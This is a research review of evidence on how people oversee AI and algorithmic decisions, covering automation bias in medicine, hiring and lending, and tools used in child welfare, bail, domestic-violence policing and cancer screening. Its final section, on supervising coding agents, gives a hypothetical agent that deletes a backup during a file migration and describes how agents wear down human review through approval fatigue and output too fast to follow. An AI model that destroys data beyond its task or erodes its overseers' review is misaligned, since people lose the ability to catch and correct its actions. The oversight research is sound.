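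The advice still changed who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women, but the bias by nationality remained. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, not automation bias, which seems only half right. The professionals did ignore a lot of useful advice, but the generic model also reversed their gender preference. In the European Commission's own summaries, EU Policy Lab (2024) emphasised that overseers largely ignored the AI, while EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they followed fair and unfair systems equally. Both can be true, because a slight influence on every decision can add up to discrimination even if people reject much of the advice. A high override rate would therefore have been poor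 evidence that these professionals were keeping the model in check.

The payment rule complicates the result, because professionals who corrected for discrimination risked losing money. In the researchers' tests, the generic models were about 91% to 92% accurate, compared with about 85% for the fair ones. The same conflict can arise at a bank that wants fair decisions but rewards profitable ones, and it concerns what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI, and said they lacked feedback on whether decisions had turned out well.

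### Physicians with faulty chatbot advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with conventional sources. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

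About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician. Assessors scored the diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with faulty advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjusted difference was 18.3 points for how often the physician's first-choice diagnosis was right.

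These are averages over all six cases, three of which had correct advice in both groups. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, physicians lost about 28 points on those cases.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the loss arose because faulty advice misled physicians who would otherwise have been right, or because the physicians lacked the help that the other group received. Other research suggests that faulty advice does at least some harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below the level people reached without it.

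Physicians can also make too little use of accurate AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without access to a language model, and access made no significant difference to their scores. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of the medical evidence, reports that they scored 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%. Making those physicians more sceptical of AI would hardly have helped, because they already gained almost nothing from a model that was more accurate than they were.

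### Explanations and displays

An explanation might help people see why an output is wrong. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. A control group had no AI, and the others received GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats.

| | Diagnosis with little or no explanation | Five possible diagnoses | Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning |
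|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over no AI, in percentage points | 5.0 (not significant) | 2.5 (not significant) | 12.2 |
| Accuracy of the AI's first choice | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Wrong diagnoses followed when the explanation was wrong too | 31% | 80% | 30% |
| Average length in words | 63 | 209 | 189 |

Spitzer and colleagues attribute the success of step-by-step reasoning to physicians' improved ability to judge whether the advice was correct. The figures fit this explanation when reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses, but not when it is compared with the diagnosis given without reasoning, because radiologists followed wrong advice equally often in those two groups. Part of the gain came from better advice, since asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it more accurate. The reasoning gave no significant advantage in cases where all three formats were equally right or equally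 wrong, although it did in a separate analysis that adjusted for correctness.

The comparison is imprecise because the set contained so few wrong diagnoses, at most seven per format. It suggests that showing the reasoning did not help radiologists detect errors at a higher rate than a bare answer did, and it gave them three times as much to read. People followed the first suggestion in the list of five even when it was wrong, so designers can't assume that a list will make people think more widely. Spitzer and colleagues think a list may create an illusion of completeness and discourage physicians from considering anything else.

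For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to an explanation is a record of its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. People reading a detailed log missed small but important errors. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With this display, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

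Confidence was also a poor guide to performance in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, but the share of defects they caught varied widely. They ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and some misread the evidence they had. A log showing that a reviewer opened every file and ran the tests would therefore not be enough to establish that the review worked.

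### Confidence scores

The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect from showing people how confident an AI system is. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a study of lie detection, suggests that this may be because people overrule a model even when they know it is very accurate. Participants saw a model's predictions together with information about its accuracy and confidence. The better of two models was right 90% of the time, but people who used it were right only 76% of the time, so they must have overturned more than 15% of its correct judgements. People are known to be poor at detecting lies, so they had little to add to the model's predictions.

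A recent trial with physicians had a better result. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes how 72 physicians with AI training received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. That half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

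That is the clearest success among these remedies, though the interval means the effect could be very small. We can't tell from the overall score whether physicians caught more errors or made better use of correct advice, or how much of the improvement came from the traffic light rather than the general information about accuracy. The traffic light was based on the average rating of three language models from different families, so it was closer to a second opinion than to a report of ChatGPT's own confidence. A model can be confident and wrong, but three others are less likely to make the same mistake. Physicians need very little time to look at a traffic light, but the hospital has to run three more models on every case.

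Confidence scores can also be used to select cases for human review. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this with 122 items on which a model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them, so many of the selected cases did need help. Showing people the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy where the model was right, but not meaningfully where it was wrong. People who saw the model's outputs adopted wrong answers more often than not. A bank that sends uncertain cases to its officers might therefore do better to hide the model's recommendation from them.

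### Answering first

Another approach is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. This keeps the AI from influencing their first judgement, but they may then hold on to that judgement too firmly. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts compared an AI system's ratings of teaching videos with their own, and could then revise their ratings. They rarely did so, and when the AI was right, they made a constructive revision in only 16% of cases.

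Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic support in which suggestions significantly improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped when physicians saw them afterwards. Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice may therefore make them rely less on good advice as well as bad. For example, a loan officer who has already decided to refuse an applicant may dismiss a model's correct recommendation to approve.

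Several studies have people answer before they see the AI's answer, but they do this to observe changes of mind rather than to test the effect of the order. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), physicians made a decision and then saw advice from GPT-4. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after they saw the AI's. To test whether answering first raises the error-detection rate, researchers would need a comparison group that sees the AI's answer from the start. Answering first also takes more time, because people have to think about each case twice.

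### Training and planted errors

Laws and frameworks mention training more often than any other remedy, but it has little experimental support. In an interview with the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested several ways to reduce automation bias, including showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The EDPS also recommends confidence levels and training in its discussion of the mammography experiment. These ideas are reasonable, but the experiment did not test them.

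The physicians in Pakistan made serious errors even after 20 hours of training. Because all of them had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation, since all 60 of its participants were trained and it tested access to a model rather than the course. The effect of training on the error-detection rate is therefore unknown.

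Planted errors have proved useful for measuring how well people check AI outputs. In *EduPanel*, experts rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 29% of errors that were off by two points on the rating scale, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. An organisation that plants only large errors will therefore overestimate how many errors its checkers catch.

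By the error formula, the two overall rates also imply that such reviewers reduce errors only if the AI is wrong in more than about 19% of cases and they correct every error they notice. If the AI is more accurate than that, they add errors. Reviewers may also fail to correct errors they notice, since *EduPanel* found that experts often recognised a bad output without changing their own rating.

Planted errors may also make people more alert, but that needs a separate test. Researchers would need to give one group regular planted errors with feedback, then compare how well that group and a group without them catch errors that neither expects. Without such a test, an organisation can justify planting errors to measure how well people catch them, but not to make people more alert. It also has to pay for the time people spend on invented cases.

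### A second reviewer

Two people should catch more errors than one, and two readers are standard in some breast screening programmes. Experiments on AI rarely isolate what the second person adds. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had radiologists read mammograms in pairs and discuss them, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it. Both rounds had two readers, so the comparison tests the effect of AI rather than of a second reader.

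In the first mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists failed to correct 54.5% of the wrong suggestions. As a rough estimate, two such readers would both fail on about 30% if they made their mistakes independently. But both would see the same plausible suggestion, so the true figure is probably between 30% and 54.5%. A second reader who does not see the suggestion would be more independent.

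Adding a second reader also increases false overrides. One very experienced radiologist overrode 17.7% of the correct suggestions. If either of two readers could change the result, that share could rise to as much as 32%. A hospital would therefore need a good way to settle disagreements, as well as roughly twice the reading time.

### From the experiment to the workplace

Experiments are good at showing cause and effect. Physicians in the Pakistani trial received good or faulty advice at random, so the advice probably caused the difference in their scores. It is much harder to predict how large the difference would be in a hospital. Sánchez classifies simulated reading experiments, and trials without the comparison group they need, as signals that call for further research. Some of the best-known studies in this field are of these two kinds.

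Wrong outputs are far more common in experiments than organisations would normally accept. In the mammography experiment, 12 of the 50 suggestions (24%) were wrong, and half of the cases in the physician trials contained errors. The error rate affects the results, so with one faulty recommendation instead of three, the average loss of 14 points might have been less than five. Half the women in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' set of mammograms had cancer, whereas radiologists in a large Swedish screening trial found about five cancers per 1,000 women with standard reading.

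The unusual mix probably affects behaviour too. People who keep meeting errors have a reason to look for them. If errors are rare at work, vigilance may fade, as Bainbridge warned, and staff may catch a smaller share of errors than participants did in the experiment. But they may also override a smaller share of correct outputs because they trust the system more. Since both rates can change, an organisation can't simply adjust an experimental result for its own model's accuracy.

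Experiments are also short. The physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, more than many clinics allow, and the recruiters made 12 choices. No participant was at the end of a night shift or had lost skills over two years of relying on the AI. *AutoAnalysis* therefore can't establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

The experimental setting could distort the results in either direction. The recruiters and bankers earned an average of €6.00 and €4.40, and no real applicant lost a job or a loan because of them, so they may have taken less care than at work. But people who know that researchers are scoring them may take more. Written cases also remove some of the information that makes a human reviewer useful. At work, a physician who doubts a recommendation can examine the patient again or call a colleague. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot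 in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used fixed texts or structured tasks, not a consultation that unfolds as the physician asks questions.

The mammography, recruitment and physician experiments used professionals, but many others rely on crowdworkers. In *AutoAnalysis*, crowdworkers tended to gain less from AI than other participants, so results from crowdworkers may underestimate what a trained loan officer can do with a model. However, radiologists in the mammography experiment followed wrong suggestions despite having much more training than a loan officer.

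The AI systems in these experiments are often several generations old by the time the results appear. Newer models make fewer mistakes on many tasks, but the mistakes they still make may be harder to spot than the errors researchers deliberately wrote into recommendations.

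## Records and trials from working services

In working services, unlike in the experiments, errors are rare, caseloads are full and decisions have real consequences. But the services seldom know which outputs were wrong. A child-welfare office, for example, can't be sure which families it should have investigated. Researchers therefore use technical faults, changes in the law or randomised trials to study how staff respond to a score.

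### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which calculates a score from 1 to 20 using county records such as those on welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health. Two models estimate each child's risk of removal from home and of another report to the hotline, and the screener sees the highest score. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to reject it.

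After the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been displaying wrong scores because database queries were returning zeros where families had a history. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to see whether screeners noticed the wrong scores. For 11,802 reports, they compared the scores displayed with those the models would have given with correct data.

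| Calls | Share that screeners sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, all other calls | About 30% |
| All calls with the mandatory label | 66% |
| Calls with the mandatory label by mistake | 57% |

Screeners compensated well for scores that were too low. They investigated about the same share of calls that should have had the mandatory label whatever the screen showed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. They compensated less for scores that were too high, and rejected 43% of calls mistakenly labelled mandatory, compared with 34% of all calls with the label. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged some rejections.

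Before the launch, the screeners investigated 58% of the calls that would have met the mandatory threshold. Afterwards they investigated 71%, so they weren't simply ignoring the tool.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this success. Screeners still had the call and the original records, which showed the correct history, and they had time to look. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. Bainbridge's prediction about lost practice implies that new screeners who have always had a score might do worse. The tool displayed no explanation or input data. Seeing the inputs might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to open the records.

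The case is good evidence that trained staff can correct a faulty system, but weaker evidence that they can correct a model's ordinary mistakes. A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the model would have calculated without the fault, and that calculation could itself be wrong about the child. The fault also distorted scores most when it left out a long family history, which is when a screener can most easily see that something is missing.

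The outcomes give some support to the screeners' decisions. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, caseworkers opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low, but for only 15% of the others. Nobody visited the families whose calls the screeners rejected, so the study can't show how many children the screeners missed.

The county has since fixed the fault and introduced newer versions of the tool. A later study of the hotline, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), estimated that the tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children. The gap was 9% with screeners making the decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that introducing the tool made little difference to racial disparities. The two findings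 are compatible if screeners were preventing a disparity that the tool would have added.

### Kentucky judges and a mandatory score

Screeners in Allegheny County had time to consult the records, but bail judges often decide in minutes. After an arrest, a judge sets the conditions for release from jail, which may include depositing money. Kentucky has assessed defendants' risk with a formula since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*. The version used from March 2011 rated defendants with 0 to 5 points as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

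From June 2011, state law required judges to consider the risk assessment and recommended that they not demand money from defendants at low or moderate risk. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that judges changed their bail decisions substantially at first, but that the share of defendants released rose only slightly. Missed court appearances and offences before trial also increased. The Intercept (2020) reported that judges then gradually returned to their old habits, and that more than half of the initial effect had disappeared by early 2016. Nobody supervised how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

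The effect also depended on the judge. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that judges in Kentucky and Virginia varied widely in how closely they followed risk assessments, and that the assessments had little effect on incarceration. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reports that in Virginia, defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones. A score can therefore change individual decisions a good deal while the total number of people in prison stays about the same.

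In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) separates the effect of recommending leniency from the effect of judges looking at the risk level, which Kentucky's law combined. Judges could already see risk levels before June 2011, so the recommendation was the new part for most of them. Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which received a lenient recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not. Lenient decisions rose by about 50%, partly because some judges had not previously looked at the risk level, which Albright estimates was true in about a fifth of cases. After allowing for this, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

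Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors. Judges could already see that these defendants were low risk, so they learned nothing new from the recommendation. Albright's explanation is that if a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge can share the blame with whoever designed the recommendation. Interviews in four large US criminal courts fit this account. Drawing on those interviews, *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025) found that judges used scores strategically to deal with competing institutional pressures.

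This is the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, because the machine may protect the person from blame. Agreement with an output doesn't show that the reviewer found it convincing. Changing the wording on a screen from "moderate risk" to "release recommended" may change staff decisions without giving staff any new information.

According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, an earlier study by Albright found that Kentucky judges used their discretion to reject low and moderate risk assessments more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and that judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for regional trends, so the tool's overall effect on racial disparities is disputed.

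In July 2013, Kentucky replaced its formula with the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that many US jurisdictions use. In 2017, it expanded a release programme to the whole state. The programme releases many people charged with minor offences before they see a judge, which removes the judge's check for those defendants.

### Spanish police and the risk of repeat violence

Most Spanish police forces use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer completes a form about the violence, the man's history and the woman's circumstances. The system combines the answers using fixed weights and produces a risk level, which determines the protection that police must provide. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025), part of Spain's Interior Ministry, counts more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women since July 2007. The Secretaría states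 that the system does not learn from its cases, so VioGén is a statistical formula and not AI in the narrower sense, but the officer's task of checking its output is much the same as it would be with AI.

Police officers can raise the risk level that Viogén assigns if they think it is too low, but they keep the automatic result in 95% of cases, according to the Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. The audit concludes that the system in effect decides which protection each woman receives. The 95% figure comes from a 2014 study, according to reframe[Tech], a German project on algorithms and the public good. Eticas also found that 45% of cases received the lowest level, which police then called "unappreciated" risk.

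Lobna Hemid went to the police in Madrid in 2022, and VioGén rated her as low risk. Officers accepted the rating and she went home without further protection. Seven weeks later her husband killed her. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprinted New York Times report, describes her case but also reports that the system has reduced repeat attacks overall. Ángeles Carmona, who headed the Spanish judiciary's observatory on domestic violence, called VioGén the best available tool for protecting women's lives, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

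Her death shows that a missed correction can be fatal, but not how often officers miss one. Even a good formula will give some women a low rating before a fatal attack if police use it millions of times. To judge the officers, one would also need to know what information they had and how women fared when officers did raise the level.

The 95% figure may also understate the officers' influence, because they supply the answers that produce the score. An officer who senses danger may ask more questions and record more risk factors, so the system produces a higher level and the officer has nothing to override. That counts as agreement, but so does accepting a level based on very little information after leaving several answers as "don't know".

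The government announced an overhaul in January 2025 after questions about the system's effectiveness (The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025). The new protocol, in effect since 30 June 2025, abolishes the lowest level, so every woman in the system is now rated at least "low". The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad acknowledges that the old label did not match later events, since some women who had it suffered serious attacks.

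The protocol also describes the officer's job in more detail:

- The officer, never the victim, completes the form, and should compare her account with other sources such as witnesses and documents.
- Police must make a first assessment before she leaves the station, and have up to 72 hours to finalise it.
- The officer makes the final decision but can change the level only upwards, on the basis of signs that the form does not capture.
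- Police reassess an extreme risk within 72 hours, a high risk within seven days and a medium risk within 30 days.
- Officers who lack the resources to provide the required protection must tell someone who can assign them, and record the problem.

Letting officers raise a risk level but not lower it is sensible, because an unnecessary increase wastes police time, while a wrong decrease could leave a woman without protection. Requiring them to base changes on information outside the form also gives them a task they may do better than the formula. But officers can't correct a level that is too high, even if the extra protection takes resources from someone in greater danger.

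Spain is still extending the system. The region of Extremadura signed up in January 2026, according to the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Convenio entre la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad y la Comunidad Autónoma* (2026). The system's legal status is still debated. Morondo Taramundi, a legal scholar at the University of Deusto, treats it as a semi-automated decision system. Under the EDPS's approach, 95% agreement would be a reason to presume that the decision is automated, even though an officer formally makes it.

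### What an override rate of 5% can mean

A police chief can't tell whether officers are doing their job just from knowing that they change 5% of the system's risk levels. The rate could be low because the system is good and its few errors are easy to spot, or because the system is poor and nobody is checking. Each of the invented services below makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, and staff override the system's output in 500 of them.

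| | Good model, attentive staff | Poor model, inattentive staff | Good model, arbitrary overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs before review | 600 | 2,000 | 600 |
| Errors corrected | 450 | 300 | 30 |
| False overrides | 50 | 200 | 470 |
| Error-detection rate | 75% | 15% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 200 | 1,900 | 1,040 |

Staff in the third service override as often as those in the first but choose their cases no better than chance. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found a similar pattern in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which studied bail judges who could override an algorithm. When they did so, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, so the court's average override rate would have hidden the few judges whose discretion was valuable.

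A change in the override rate is just as hard to interpret. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a 2024 study, found that shortly before a re-election vote, judges who were standing became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so the extra agreement did not reflect better use of the algorithm. A manager who watched only the override rate might have thought that the judges had learned to trust the algorithm.

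Outcomes can separate these possibilities, but the decision often makes the outcome impossible to observe, as when the bank refuses an applicant. If police protect a woman with a high rating and no attack follows, the rating may have been too high or the protection may have worked. Angelova and colleagues had to develop statistical methods to account for the missing outcomes of defendants who stayed in jail, and most police forces or banks would struggle to repeat their analysis.

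An organisation can still learn from a low rate by asking experts to assess a random sample of the cases where staff accepted the output, without showing them the score. If the experts often disagree with the accepted outputs, staff may be missing errors. However, expert judgement is not the same as a known outcome, and experts can miss the same errors as staff.

### One radiologist or two

Outcomes are easier to see in cancer screening, because many cancers that radiologists miss cause symptoms later. Doctors call a cancer that appears between two screening rounds an interval cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial used interval cancers to test whether AI could safely reduce the number of radiologists who read each mammogram.

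In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a system rated each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score and, for higher scores, marks on suspicious areas, but they decided which women to recall for further tests.

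Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers that radiologists found at screening, and Gommers and colleagues (2026) added the interval cancers from two years of follow-up. After exclusions, the two groups contained 53,043 and 52,872 women.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
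| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers, including interval cancers, that radiologists found at screening. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Its interval cancer rate was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was below the researchers' preset limit of 1.20, so the trial showed that the new arrangement was not unacceptably worse. The difference could be due to chance, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

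Some of the additional cancers may never have harmed the women. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next screening. Many of the others might have been found at that next screening, and finding them sooner would be a benefit if earlier treatment helped. Of the 76, 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to remain harmless. Results from later screening rounds should help to show how many of the 76 would have stayed harmless.

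MASAI is consistent with the experiment in which 27 radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. That experiment contained many planted errors, whereas MASAI used a real system on women, fewer than 1% of whom had cancer. MASAI's radiologists may also have followed some of the AI's wrong suggestions. The trial showed that radiologists and AI together found more cancer without recalling many more healthy women, but it did not show how many AI errors the radiologists caught.

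The division of work probably helped. MASAI had a radiologist read every case and used AI to decide where a second one would be most useful, instead of having someone check every AI output. This is close to the selective review that made the loan officer more useful in the earlier calculation, but it creates a risk that a bank's reviewer doesn't face. If the AI gives a low score to a mammogram that shows a cancer, the woman doesn't get the second reader who might have found it. The interval cancer results suggest that this did not happen often enough to outweigh the benefits.

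The trial took place in one region of Sweden, with one AI system and moderately to highly experienced radiologists. A service with less experienced readers could not count on the same result, because a reader's skill matters more when there is no second reader.

### Colonoscopies after the AI arrived

MASAI measured how radiologists performed with AI, but not how they would have performed if someone had switched it off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a Polish study, investigated that question for doctors who perform colonoscopies. It covers four centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible polyps on the live video while the doctor examines the bowel.

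After the centres introduced AI, they used it for some colonoscopies and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
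|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, examinations without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, examinations with it | 734 | 25.3% |

The drop of 6.0 percentage points in unaided examinations had a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after adjustment for factors including patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain it. Bainbridge's argument gives reason to expect a decline, and the researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's marks may become less focused without them.

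However, the study did not randomly assign centres to start using AI, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors with more patients may have been more tired or rushed. The patients in the second period may also have had fewer adenomas. The study could not rule this out, because nobody examined them twice to count the growths that the doctors missed.

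The bottom row of the table strengthens these objections. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier. AI usually raises detection in trials, so a general cause such as workload or a different mix of patients seems at least as plausible as lost skill. A severe loss of skill that AI only partly offset would produce the same figures, but three months is a short time for experts to lose that much skill. A change in attention could happen faster and might be easier to reverse.

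The study therefore does not prove that AI causes doctors to lose skills, but it is a good reason for hospitals to measure how doctors perform without AI. A hospital that records only AI-assisted results would not notice a decline until the system went offline.

### Roles, time and information

Gaube and colleagues say that oversight depends on organisational factors, including available time and clear responsibilities. The five services differed considerably in both, and in what staff could see besides the system's output.

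| Service | Person's role | Time | Information besides the output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny | Screener decides, supervisor approves some rejections | Enough to look through records | The call and the original records | Staff partly compensated for wrong scores |
| Kentucky | Judge decides and may ignore the recommendation | Often minutes | Details of the defendant and alleged offence | Early effect faded |
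| VioGén | Officer completes the form and can raise the level | Up to 72 hours for the final version, under the 2025 rules | Interviews and other sources | Few changes, quality of changes unknown |
| MASAI | One or two radiologists decide on recall | Fewer readings, no published limit per reading | The mammogram itself | More cancers found, no sign of more interval cancers |
| Polish colonoscopy | Doctor examines with or without AI | More examinations after AI arrived | The live video | Unaided detection fell |

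The two services with the best results, Allegheny and MASAI, gave staff direct access to the evidence and asked them to make a decision they already knew how to make without AI. Both specified when a second person was needed. Allegheny required a supervisor's approval when the removal score was high, and MASAI required a second reading when the AI score was high. Kentucky gave judges wide powers but no feedback on whether they were right to depart from the recommendation, and the early change in their decisions did not last.

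Neither information nor formal authority alone explains the pattern. The Polish doctors saw the same live video before and after AI arrived, and the judges had more formal authority than anyone else in the table. Time seems important in Allegheny and possibly in Poland, but none of the studies varied only time. MASAI's workload figure counts readings, not minutes, so it can't show whether radiologists used some of the saved time to look more carefully at difficult mammograms.

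### What observational data cannot settle

Allegheny's screeners had access to good records, had worked without the tool before, and saw no explanations that could distract them. Because these conditions occurred together, the hotline's data can't show which of them mattered, and another county that copied only the access to records might not get the same results. A county could test this by training new screeners in different ways and comparing how they handle scores that its researchers know to be wrong. False scores on real calls could endanger children, so the test would have to use archived cases, which would make it less realistic.

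Before-and-after comparisons have a different problem, because a service that introduces AI usually changes other things too. Kentucky changed the law and the recommendation at the same time, and Albright could separate their effects only because some cases received no recommendation. Polish hospitals could have learned more by introducing AI at randomly chosen centres first. If unaided detection had fallen only at those centres, the drop would have been much harder to attribute to the season or the patients.

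The randomised MASAI trial compared AI-supported reading with reading by two radiologists. It had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show how much the remaining radiologist added. Testing that would mean letting software clear some mammograms that no person had read. A safer first step would be to record the AI's decision before the radiologist sees the image, then follow up the women on whom the two disagreed. If the radiologist recalled a woman against the AI's advice, further tests would soon show whether the recall was right. If the radiologist cleared a woman despite a high AI score, the hospital might have to wait two years for her next screening to find out.

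## Usage data on people supervising AI agents

Someone who supervises an AI agent may face hundreds of linked actions in an afternoon, most of them harmless, whereas the radiologists in the MASAI trial judged one woman's mammogram at a time. Most public data on how people handle this supervision comes from coding agents, which write software, run commands and change files. The companies that sell these agents collected nearly all of that data.

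### Four places for a person

Suppose an engineer at the bank asks an agent to move ten years of loan files from an old database to a new one. The agent could stop before every command and wait for approval. The engineer would then be a gate under Baum and Laux's causal test, but would see each command in isolation, with little indication of what it will lead to.

The agent could instead propose a plan, such as copying the files, comparing the totals and deleting the originals, and start once the engineer accepts it. The engineer then makes one decision instead of hundreds, but the plan may not show that the agent will also delete a backup with a similar name.

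If the engineer lets the agent run without asking for approval and watches it, they have to spot a wrong command before it finishes. If they inspect only the finished database, they can easily repair copying mistakes as long as the originals still exist, but they may not be able to recover a deleted backup.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, separately from how capable it is. The bank could therefore require human approval for a very capable agent's actions, or let a simple agent run alone where mistakes would do little harm.

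### How agents can weaken review

In their August 2026 position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that current agents make people worse at supervising them. They begin with the user's two roles. The engineer wants the files moved but also has to judge whether each step is safe, so every refusal delays the engineer's own work. Repeated requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

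An agent's output is also hard to follow. It includes reasoning, plans, commands and messages to other components, often produced faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

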